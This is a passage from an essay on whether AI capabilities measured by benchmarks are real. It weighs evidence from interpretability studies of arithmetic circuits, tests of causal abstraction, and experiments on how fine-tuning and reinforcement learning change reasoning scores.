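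Their results still leave some differences. On a statistical measure of the distance between two groups, networks with fixed attention and networks with learned attention were only about 0.03 apart in how their neurons were tuned, but 0.77 apart in gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that gradient symmetricity misclassifies some networks, and they report that a few neurons in networks with learned attention already respond to the sum of the angles. The two designs probably start from the same geometry but use attention to different degrees.

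Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on how finely we describe what they do, as Bechtel and Mundale would expect. They use the same algorithm if we describe it only as combining frequencies. But the dependence on distance is a difference in how the networks add, so it is probably relevant by Polger and Shapiro's standard.

Networks that use the same algorithm can still differ in ways that matter when someone damages or retrains them. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed how training divides the learning signal among neurons. Ordinary training produced networks that used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer, while the altered training spread the same computation over about 254. Accuracy on new pairs was similar, at 99.8% and 97.6% respectively. The spread-out networks coped better when the researchers deleted neurons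 at random, but the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.

### Other groups, other accounts

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the circle method to other mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon. They proposed that networks represent each operation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Adding angles on a circle is a special case. Four networks trained on addition with a modulus of 113 from different random starts all used the circle method but settled on different frequencies, including 16, 30 and 56 in one and 11, 12 and 18 in another.

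The proposed formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variance in those four networks' logits, but for only 46% to 67% in three networks trained on the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on rearrangements of a list, under the same conditions, and found that they worked by sorting the rearrangements into related sets. McCracken and colleagues credit that paper with refuting the claim that the matrix method is universal. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then argued that both earlier accounts had missed much of the networks' structure. Their own account fits a large fraction of the networks they studied, but not all.

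If experts can describe such small networks in several incompatible ways, we should be cautious when someone reports that two large models use different mechanisms. The analysts may have described the same mechanism in different ways.

### Do models converge?

Multiple realizability would matter less if models became more alike inside as they improved. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) claims that networks trained on different data, even when one is trained on text and another on images, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". One way to test this is to give two models the same set of inputs and list, for each input, which other inputs each model represents most similarly to it. The more the two models' lists overlap, the more alike their representations are. By this measure, better models are more alike.

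In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) checked how much similarity between models would appear by chance. If an analyst compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and reports the best match, larger models will tend to score higher because they have more layers. To correct for this, the analyst can shuffle the inputs of one model, which destroys any real correspondence, and measure how high the best match still is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that after this correction, the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare representations as a whole. It remained for measures that compare lists of nearest neighbours, which means that larger models are more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

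Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend when analysts apply it to the best match over layers, so convergence as a whole remains an open question. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and what counts as the same. Bechtel and Mundale's worry applies here too, because a loose enough standard makes almost any two models count as alike. The evidence for convergence in the neighbour lists is good, but there is much less evidence for anything stronger.

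Even if models' representations converge, that wouldn't show that the models compute in the same way. Both of Zhong and colleagues' networks placed numbers on circles, so comparing only their number representations could miss the differences in how they added. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similar gap between representation and computation in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure of overall similarity, so some of the resemblance must come from the models' shared design.

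### Comparing mechanisms in language models

Direct comparisons of mechanisms give mixed results. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reviews evidence that larger or further trained versions of a model often keep the same mechanisms, and that further training often strengthens them. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that induction heads recur across models of different sizes. These heads are parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

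Mechanisms seem to vary more between models when tasks are more complex. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that three models with about a billion parameters each used different mechanisms for tasks composed of simpler ones, depending on their architecture. It warns that if this also holds for the largest models, a mechanism found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to GPT-4. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that the same programming languages share the most machinery across models that write code, but that the amount they share differs from model to model.

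A single model can also do one task in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a more radical kind of multiple realizability, in which one system realises the same state differently at different times. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In all three models tested, the mechanism found on one variant of the task sometimes did not explain the model's behaviour on another. This suggests that a single model may not have one mechanism for the whole task, although the method for finding mechanisms could also be at fault.

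Most of this research covers models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it doesn't show whether the most capable models from different developers solve the same problems in the same way.

### A test

If models get equal scores through different mechanisms, the capability may still be real at a higher level, just as money is real even though it takes different physical forms. But Kim's objection implies that the models should perform differently under new conditions. Evaluators could test this by sorting models with equal scores by mechanism and writing down where each mechanism should fail. They would then test every model under a condition that should affect the mechanisms differently. If the mechanism matters, results should differ more between the groups than within them, and in the predicted direction.

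Suppose that twenty models each solve 80% of four-step reasoning problems. Ten work through the steps, and the other ten recognise familiar combinations of question and answer. If the steps are equally hard and errors are independent, the first ten succeed at each step about 94.6% of the time, since 0.946⁴ is 0.80, and they should solve about 64% of eight-step problems. The other ten should do little better than guessing if the longer combinations are unfamiliar, so an average over all twenty would describe neither group.

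Modular addition can't provide new inputs for such a test, because there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs and both networks solved them all. Zhong and colleagues created a new condition by removing circles, and the two networks then behaved differently, as the formulas predict. However, they compared only two networks, which also differed in design, so the design rather than the mechanism might explain the result. A better experiment would use many networks near the attention strength at which they switch from learning Pizza to learning Clock, where nearly identical designs can learn different methods.

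The capability could still be real even if the two groups' performance diverged. "Reasoning" could still be a true description of what both groups do on short problems, but evaluators would need separate evidence from each group before making claims about long ones. If the groups performed similarly under many varied conditions, Kim's objection would no longer be convincing for that capability. Similar performance under a single condition wouldn't be enough, because two mechanisms can easily have the same weakness.

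The number of models tested can also be misleading. If a dozen models from one developer use the same mechanism, their agreement is weak evidence about other developers' models, just as the geologist would learn nothing about nephrite from a dozen more pieces of jadeite.

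## Does finding a mechanism confirm a capability?

Researchers can sort models by mechanism only if they can find the mechanisms. They have found some in small networks that do modular addition, and mechanistic interpretability researchers are trying to do the same for language models. If they found a mechanism for "reasoning", realists could point to something inside a model that the word refers to, which they can't do with benchmark scores alone.

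### How researchers look for a mechanism

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to find out which.

Lindsey and colleagues began by looking for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. As a model processes text, its neurons produce numbers called activations, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a substitute for the model's neurons that has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled features by the texts that activated them, and found some that responded to Texas, for example.

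Next they traced the circuit, the parts that produce this answer and the connections between them. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". There was also a shortcut that bypassed the "Texas" features.

This circuit is in the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, at least on this prompt. But they say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they describe are ones where it succeeded.

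Activation patching is a simpler test that doesn't require a substitute model. Suppose a model correctly adds 36 and 59. A researcher records its activations, then gives it 21 + 59 and replaces some of the new activations with the recorded ones. If the answer changes from 80 to 95, the recorded activations that were swapped in carry the information that the first number was 36.

### When an algorithm matches a network

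*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. One proposal is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends as a common language to help researchers avoid "just-so" stories. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables and if intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network.

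In the earlier sentence, Mary and John go to the shop and John gives a drink to someone. A simple algorithm for completing it uses one variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. John is named second, so the algorithm outputs Mary. In a different sentence, Anna and Tom go to the shop and Anna gives the drink, so the variable's value is "first". If we copy that value into the algorithm while it is processing the sentence about Mary and John, it will output John.

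To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers copy the matching activations from the Anna sentence into the John sentence. If it does, the network should now also answer "John", although no sensible reading of the sentence gives that answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. An explanation that fits only the network's ordinary answers would usually fail this test.

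### The vindication argument

A realist can use such discoveries to argue that a capability construct is more than a convenient label.

1. "Addition ability" predicts how a model answers certain questions.
2. Researchers find a mechanism in the model that produces those answers.
3. So "addition ability" refers to something real in the model that helps cause its scores.

The argument from mechanism is better than the one from successful prediction because researchers have changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. It also meets MacCorquodale and Meehl's requirement that a hypothetical construct fit what scientists know at the next lower level of explanation.

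As it stands, though, the argument would confirm a capability behind any output, because everything a network outputs has some cause inside it. The person who passed the bar exam by memorising the answers had a mechanism too, but it wasn't knowledge of the law. To confirm a capability, the mechanism has to work across the range of cases that the capability's name covers, including unfamiliar ones. Interfering with it should also affect those cases much more than unrelated ones.

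### Three accounts of addition

Arithmetic is a good test because several groups have looked for its mechanism in general-purpose language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They argue that all three models use a form of the Clock, the method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues had found in small networks.

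On their account, a model represents each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together these make a shape like a helix. For 36 + 59, adding the angles on the circle that repeats every 10 gives 5, the last digit of the answer, and adding them on the circle that repeats every 100 gives 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that last circle, so a small error could give 94 or 96, but the circle that repeats every 2 separates odd from even numbers, which rules both out. The line can distinguish 95 from 195.

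Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching. In GPT-J, restoring only the helix for the first number had 86% of the effect of restoring all the activations at that position. They also found that attention layers copy the two helices to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one, which is the core of the Clock.

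Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but found instead that most of the important neurons follow narrow rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3-8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron computes the answer, but their small contributions add up to give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

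The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They attribute the limited damage partly to the other rules, which still favoured the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell almost to zero when they disabled 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the problem.

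Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of single-digit sums to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1, so a model's explanation of its own arithmetic is poor evidence about the mechanism.

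These accounts probably conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle that repeats every 2, and a neuron that responds to a range of answers could be reading the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of important neurons repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. So the rules may describe in individual neurons part of what the helix describes in the whole network. But Nikankin and colleagues think such repeating patterns are only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods a model combines.

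### Confirmed, split or dissolved

Looking for a construct's mechanism can show that the construct covers more than one real thing, as happened with memory in psychology. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards Molaison could form almost no new memories of events. Yet Brenda Milner found that he got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. Psychologists came to distinguish memory for facts and events from memory for skills.

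Finding the mechanisms behind a set of behaviours can confirm a construct if one mechanism does what people attributed to the construct. If separate mechanisms do different parts, the finding can show that the construct should be split into several. It could also give reason to abandon the construct, if the causes are no more alike than the behaviours they produce.

Finding the helix confirms something narrower than "arithmetic ability". Kantamneni and Tegmark also patched the helix into GPT-J on other tasks and compared it with a principal-component summary of the activations. The table converts their results into shares of the effect of restoring all the activations.

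| Task | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% |

The helix does better than the components on addition and subtraction but worse on the rest, so the model probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out. Nikankin and colleagues also found a partial split between the four operations. About 45% of the neurons that were important for each operation were not important for any of the others.

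Of the mechanisms found for addition, the bag of heuristics comes closest to showing that there is no single ability to add. It resembles Thomson's theory of intelligence, in which many small elements combine to produce what looks like a single ability. No general rule for adding any two numbers appears in these neurons, but together they are a real cause of the model usually getting sums right within the range the researchers tested. Whether they confirm that the model "can add" therefore depends on whether the phrase means applying a general rule or usually getting those sums right. In that second sense, an instrumentalist could fairly reply that "addition ability" is a name for whatever the collection of neurons achieves.

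Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using two paths, one that estimates the sum and one that finds its last digit. These paths are less separate than they seem, because an exact answer needs both. They are more like two parts of one mechanism than like Henry Molaison's two kinds of memory, since he lost one kind and kept the other.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the strongest evidence for confirmation. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in texts that contain no written sums, such as tables of astronomical measurements. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The mechanism works wherever the text calls for that sum, so it does more than help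 the model pass arithmetic tests with prompts like "36 + 59 =".

We may not be able to tell from the mechanism alone which verdict is right. The philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2009 that human interests help to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms count as the same type. If so, someone who counts the estimate and the last digit as separate mechanisms isn't overlooking any fact about the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers need philosophers' help to clarify their concepts, and deciding what counts as one mechanism seems a good example. But whether damage to one path leaves the other working is a matter of fact, whatever our interests, and psychologists divided memory into separate systems because of facts like this.

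Even a confirmed mechanism may not explain why one model scores higher than another. Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B, yet the helix for the sum had less causal influence in Llama than in the other two. The best of the three models at addition apparently relied least on this mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's different design is responsible.

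### From addition to reasoning

Freiesleben's complaint that interpretability has explained only narrow behaviours is still fair. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, reports significant progress but no unified theory of the mechanisms. It distinguishes implicit reasoning, which happens inside the network, from explicit reasoning, which the model writes out.

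Implicit reasoning is easier to trace. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) examines how GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, processes 100 questions that require combining two facts. Layers 0 to 10 seem to retrieve the first fact, and a cluster of activity in layers 17 to 22 may reflect combining it with the second. The researchers wanted to understand why editing a fact in a model can fail to change the conclusions the model draws from it. For instance, an edited model may place Dallas in a new state when asked directly but still name Austin as the capital of the state Dallas is in.

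*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the circuits behind written deductions. It notes that earlier research found circuits for arithmetic, syllogisms and propositional logic, but mostly when the model answers at once. When a model writes out its steps, each step becomes input for the next, so the text is part of the mechanism. "Reasoning" might therefore turn out to be two capabilities, much as memory did.

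Realists can reply that a broad capability might consist of narrow mechanisms that a model reuses. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for preeclampsia became active, although the prompt never mentioned it, and the model suggested visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of another possible diagnosis.

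In both the preeclampsia and Dallas cases, the model reaches its answer through an unstated intermediate step. That similarity gives some support to realism about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the same components combine the information in both. Researchers could look for components that matter in both cases and disable them. If the model could still recall single facts about Texas and about preeclampsia but could no longer combine facts in either case, a mechanism for one broad kind of reasoning would be much more plausible.

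### Many explanations of one network

Even for a tiny network, thousands of explanations may pass the standard tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds. The two methods always give the same output but use different intermediate steps.

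In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They averaged 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that might implement each one. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 places altogether.

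The problem grew with network size. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one. These are toy networks, and a language model may allow fewer explanations because it has to do so many things with the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues accept that possibility but think anyone who believes the problem disappears at larger scales has to show why.

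They also suggest that we might not need a unique explanation if the one we have lets us predict and control the network. That is reasonable advice for engineers but awkward for a realist, because it judges mechanisms by their usefulness, which is how instrumentalists judge capabilities.

A better reply is that the network computes XOR under all of these explanations, which differ only in how it does so. Non-uniqueness therefore only slightly weakens the claim that a model has some mechanism for addition. It weakens claims about whether that mechanism is one thing or several more, because two equally successful explanations could imply opposite answers.

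### Translations that fit anything

Causal abstraction has a more serious weakness. It requires a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, but its definition doesn't limit how complicated that translation can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. One assumption is that every layer preserves all the information about the input. A powerful enough translation can then recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it, so the match can come from the translation rather than the network.

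The experiments go further than the proof, using language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the algorithm that records whether the giver is named first or second. With a flexible translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. By this test, an untrained network has the mechanism for the task, so the vindication argument would confirm a capability that the network lacks.

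The usual remedy is to allow only linear translations, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it. With this limit, accuracy in the largest model roughly followed the model's own progress during training, as it should if the test detects something the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify the limit, and linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can supply some of the accuracy themselves.

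They also found that a flexible translation failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to build it. This suggests that the translation had memorised particular names instead of finding how the network represents the order of people in a sentence. Researchers who want to confirm a capability should therefore check that their description works on new cases, and that they can't find the same mechanism in a network without the capability.

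Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix does fairly well by this standard. They chose its form in advance, one line and four circles, so it had little room to fit arbitrary patterns. It also worked on numbers they had left out of the fit. When they fitted a helix to the same numbers in shuffled order, patching it in no longer helped the model add.

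## Testing capabilities by fine-tuning and ablation

Researchers can test whether a capability helps cause benchmark scores before they have found its mechanism. They change the model by training it further (fine-tuning) or disabling part of it (ablation), and see which scores change. Realists should welcome such experiments, because their view is a claim about causes.

### What counts as an intervention

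On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates why the change has to be made in the right way. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect, but being treated raises their hopes and they recover faster. Giving them the drug changed their recovery, but the drug itself didn't cause them to recover faster.

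Woodward therefore requires a "surgical" intervention. The intervention alone must set the value of X, and it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the placebo effect did. Whatever prompted the intervention must not affect Y by such a route either, and other causes of Y must stay as they were. If training on maths raises a model's coding score, this shows that reasoning ability affects coding, but only if the training didn't also help in another way, such as by teaching the model to finish its answers.

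Psychologists can rarely meet these conditions when X is a state of mind. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, calls their interventions "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, give the example of experiments on whether people can use up their self-control. Someone who has had to resist eating cookies may do worse at a difficult puzzle. But resisting cookies may also make people angry or less motivated, and either could explain the result. Psychologists measure self-control, anger and motivation indirectly, so they can't easily check which of them they changed.

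Some of this is easier with language models. A researcher can train one copy of a model, leave another unchanged, and compare them on any number of benchmarks without either copy learning from the tests. The researcher also knows exactly which weights changed. But no single weight determines reasoning ability, and fine-tuning can change billions of weights. The comparison can show that training raised a score, but not whether it did so by raising the ability.

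### The proportional-gain test

The factor model's prediction about reasoning effort also applies to training. If training raises θ by Δ and does nothing else, each score should rise in proportion to its loading, so dividing each gain by its loading should give the same number for every benchmark:

gain_j / λ_j = Δ

The table compares this prediction with training that mostly helps on one benchmark. The gains are in standard deviations of the scores across models.

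| Factor loading | Gain if θ rises by 1 | Gain ÷ loading | Gain from narrow training | Gain ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at the benchmark with a loading of 0.9 would see the same gain in both cases.

In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) turn this prediction into a formal test. They call a factor model "basic" if it describes how the indicators correlate. They call it "structural" if, in addition, outside causes affect the indicators only through the latent variable and the indicators themselves have no further effects. A basic model can fit the data perfectly even when the structural one is false.

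The same proportions must hold for anything related to the scores, not just for deliberate treatments. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to deaths among 12,135 people who had answered a five-statement questionnaire on life satisfaction. Agreement with each of four statements was associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of dying over the next four years. Agreement with the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", was associated with almost no difference in risk. The test rejected the structural model (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider the questionnaire useful as a summary, which is how an instrumentalist would treat it.

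Evaluators could run the test on existing leaderboards, with the developer as the outside variable. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images, which suggests that a one-factor structural model would fail.

Failing the test could mean that there are several abilities, or that the training raised one ability and damaged something else, and the test doesn't show which explanation is right. The loadings come from comparing different models, so the test works only if they also apply to changes within a single model.

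Passing doesn't prove that there is a single ability either. In Thomson's sampling model, test i draws on a share p_i of many small elements and has a loading of √p_i. If training improved every element equally, each standardised gain would be proportional to √p_i, so the scores would pass even though no single ability exists. A pass is stronger evidence of a single ability after narrow training, such as training on maths alone, because there is less reason to expect narrow training to improve every element.

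With several factors, the gains must equal ΛΔ, where Δ lists the rise in each factor. In the earlier example with four benchmarks, maths and science would have to gain equally, and so would coding and agent tasks. But the same requirements follow from all three descriptions of those benchmarks, so we can't use the test to determine which axes are right.

### Format, length and willingness

Training can raise scores without improving the ability evaluators want to measure. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems on a benchmark but puts half of those answers where the marking program doesn't check. It scores 30%, and training that fixes only this habit will double its score. Training can also raise scores by making a model write longer answers, which gives it more room to work through a problem, or by making it attempt questions it used to refuse.

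These changes can affect many benchmarks at once, which can look like a rise in general ability. An untrained copy of the model is a poor control for them. A copy trained on problems the model could already solve, with the same format and similar lengths, would be better. Evaluators could also count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

### What training on maths improves

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well at maths, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. Those models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths problems by different methods.

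In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and training made those with correct final answers more likely. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
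| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised all twelve scores in the study, as we would expect if it increased a general ability on which every benchmark loads positively. Supervised training raised the average maths score from 27.7% to 49.8% but lowered the coding score and all four scores on tasks that need little reasoning. A rise in that ability alone can't lower a score that loads positively on it, so supervised training must have changed something else, whether or not it also improved reasoning.

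Part of that was probably a change in how the model answered. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the marking program couldn't read most of the answers, not that the model had become worse than chance at spotting made-up claims. The leap on ACPBench looks suspicious for the same reason. That leap also appeared in a third copy of the model, which had learned from shorter solutions and improved much less at maths.

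ACPBench also distorts the summary figure. Huan and colleagues divide a model's average relative gain on other reasoning tasks by its average relative gain in maths, and report 79.6% for reinforcement learning and 68.6% for supervised training. Without ACPBench, the published scores give about 15% for reinforcement learning and roughly zero for supervised training. Some transfer to science and coding remains after reinforcement learning, but it is much smaller than the summary figure.

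Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's activations and word choice less than supervised training did. Reinforcement learning was therefore probably the less fat-handed method, which makes its results better evidence about reasoning. A full proportional-gain test would also require each benchmark's loading and the spread of its scores across models.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

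Even if reinforcement learning improves reasoning scores in general, it might only make a model use an ability it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* Beyond the Base Model?, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

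pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves each of two problems, A and B, on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves A on 60% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 30%. But given 128 attempts, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both problems, and the trained one will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models for maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it when allowed 128 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers currently use it, makes models find solutions more efficiently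 but doesn't give them new reasoning ability.

Lucky guesses could explain some late successes, so the researchers read the models' solutions to the hardest school maths problems they solved. Of the 25 problems the untrained model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. For the trained model, it was 23 of 25. A reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), argues that the training mainly rewards correct reasoning and not just correct answers. Pass@k can miss an improvement in reasoning because it counts a right answer reached by bad reasoning as a success. The hand checks reduce this concern, but they cover few problems.

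Evidence from inside the models also suggests that much of the ability was there before fine-tuning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) cites 2025 work by Venhoff and colleagues as showing that base models, which have learned only to predict text, already contain patterns of activity that correspond to steps of reasoning. On this account, fine-tuning teaches a model when to use those steps. That supports realism about the individual steps. But knowing when to use a step may be part of reasoning, just as knowing when to use a tactic is part of being good at chess.

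A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a model had failed on all 256 attempts before training. The model became able to solve some of them, but as training went on, it lost the ability to solve more and more of the problems it had solved before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems a model can no longer solve after training, as well as its final score.

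But some of the newly solved problems may not reflect new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The same untrained model would solve some of these problems in a second batch of 256 attempts, so researchers need to compare the trained model's results with that second batch.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that improving a model's existing skills can let it solve new problems. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% accuracy per step, it will succeed about once in 13. The model hasn't learned any new steps, but it goes from almost never solving the problem in 256 attempts to almost always solving it. Whether it "already had" the ability depends on whether we mean the ability to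 take each step or to solve the whole problem.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with problems a model never solves. In a common method, each attempt's influence on training depends on how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from those attempts.

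Cai and colleagues trained their models on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what each model could solve, then used reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The result shows that training can raise the limit, but not that reinforcement learning can do so alone. With so few worked solutions, the training might have taught the models new methods or brought out methods they already had.

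Bangera and Gupta tracked a model with one billion parameters across 13 checkpoints from its reinforcement learning. Its success rate on single attempts at school maths problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but simple classifiers reading its activations became no better at detecting arithmetic errors planted in the solutions. Bangera and Gupta take this as evidence that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented mistakes in reasoning. However, the improvement was small, and the earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps of training. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems out of 128.

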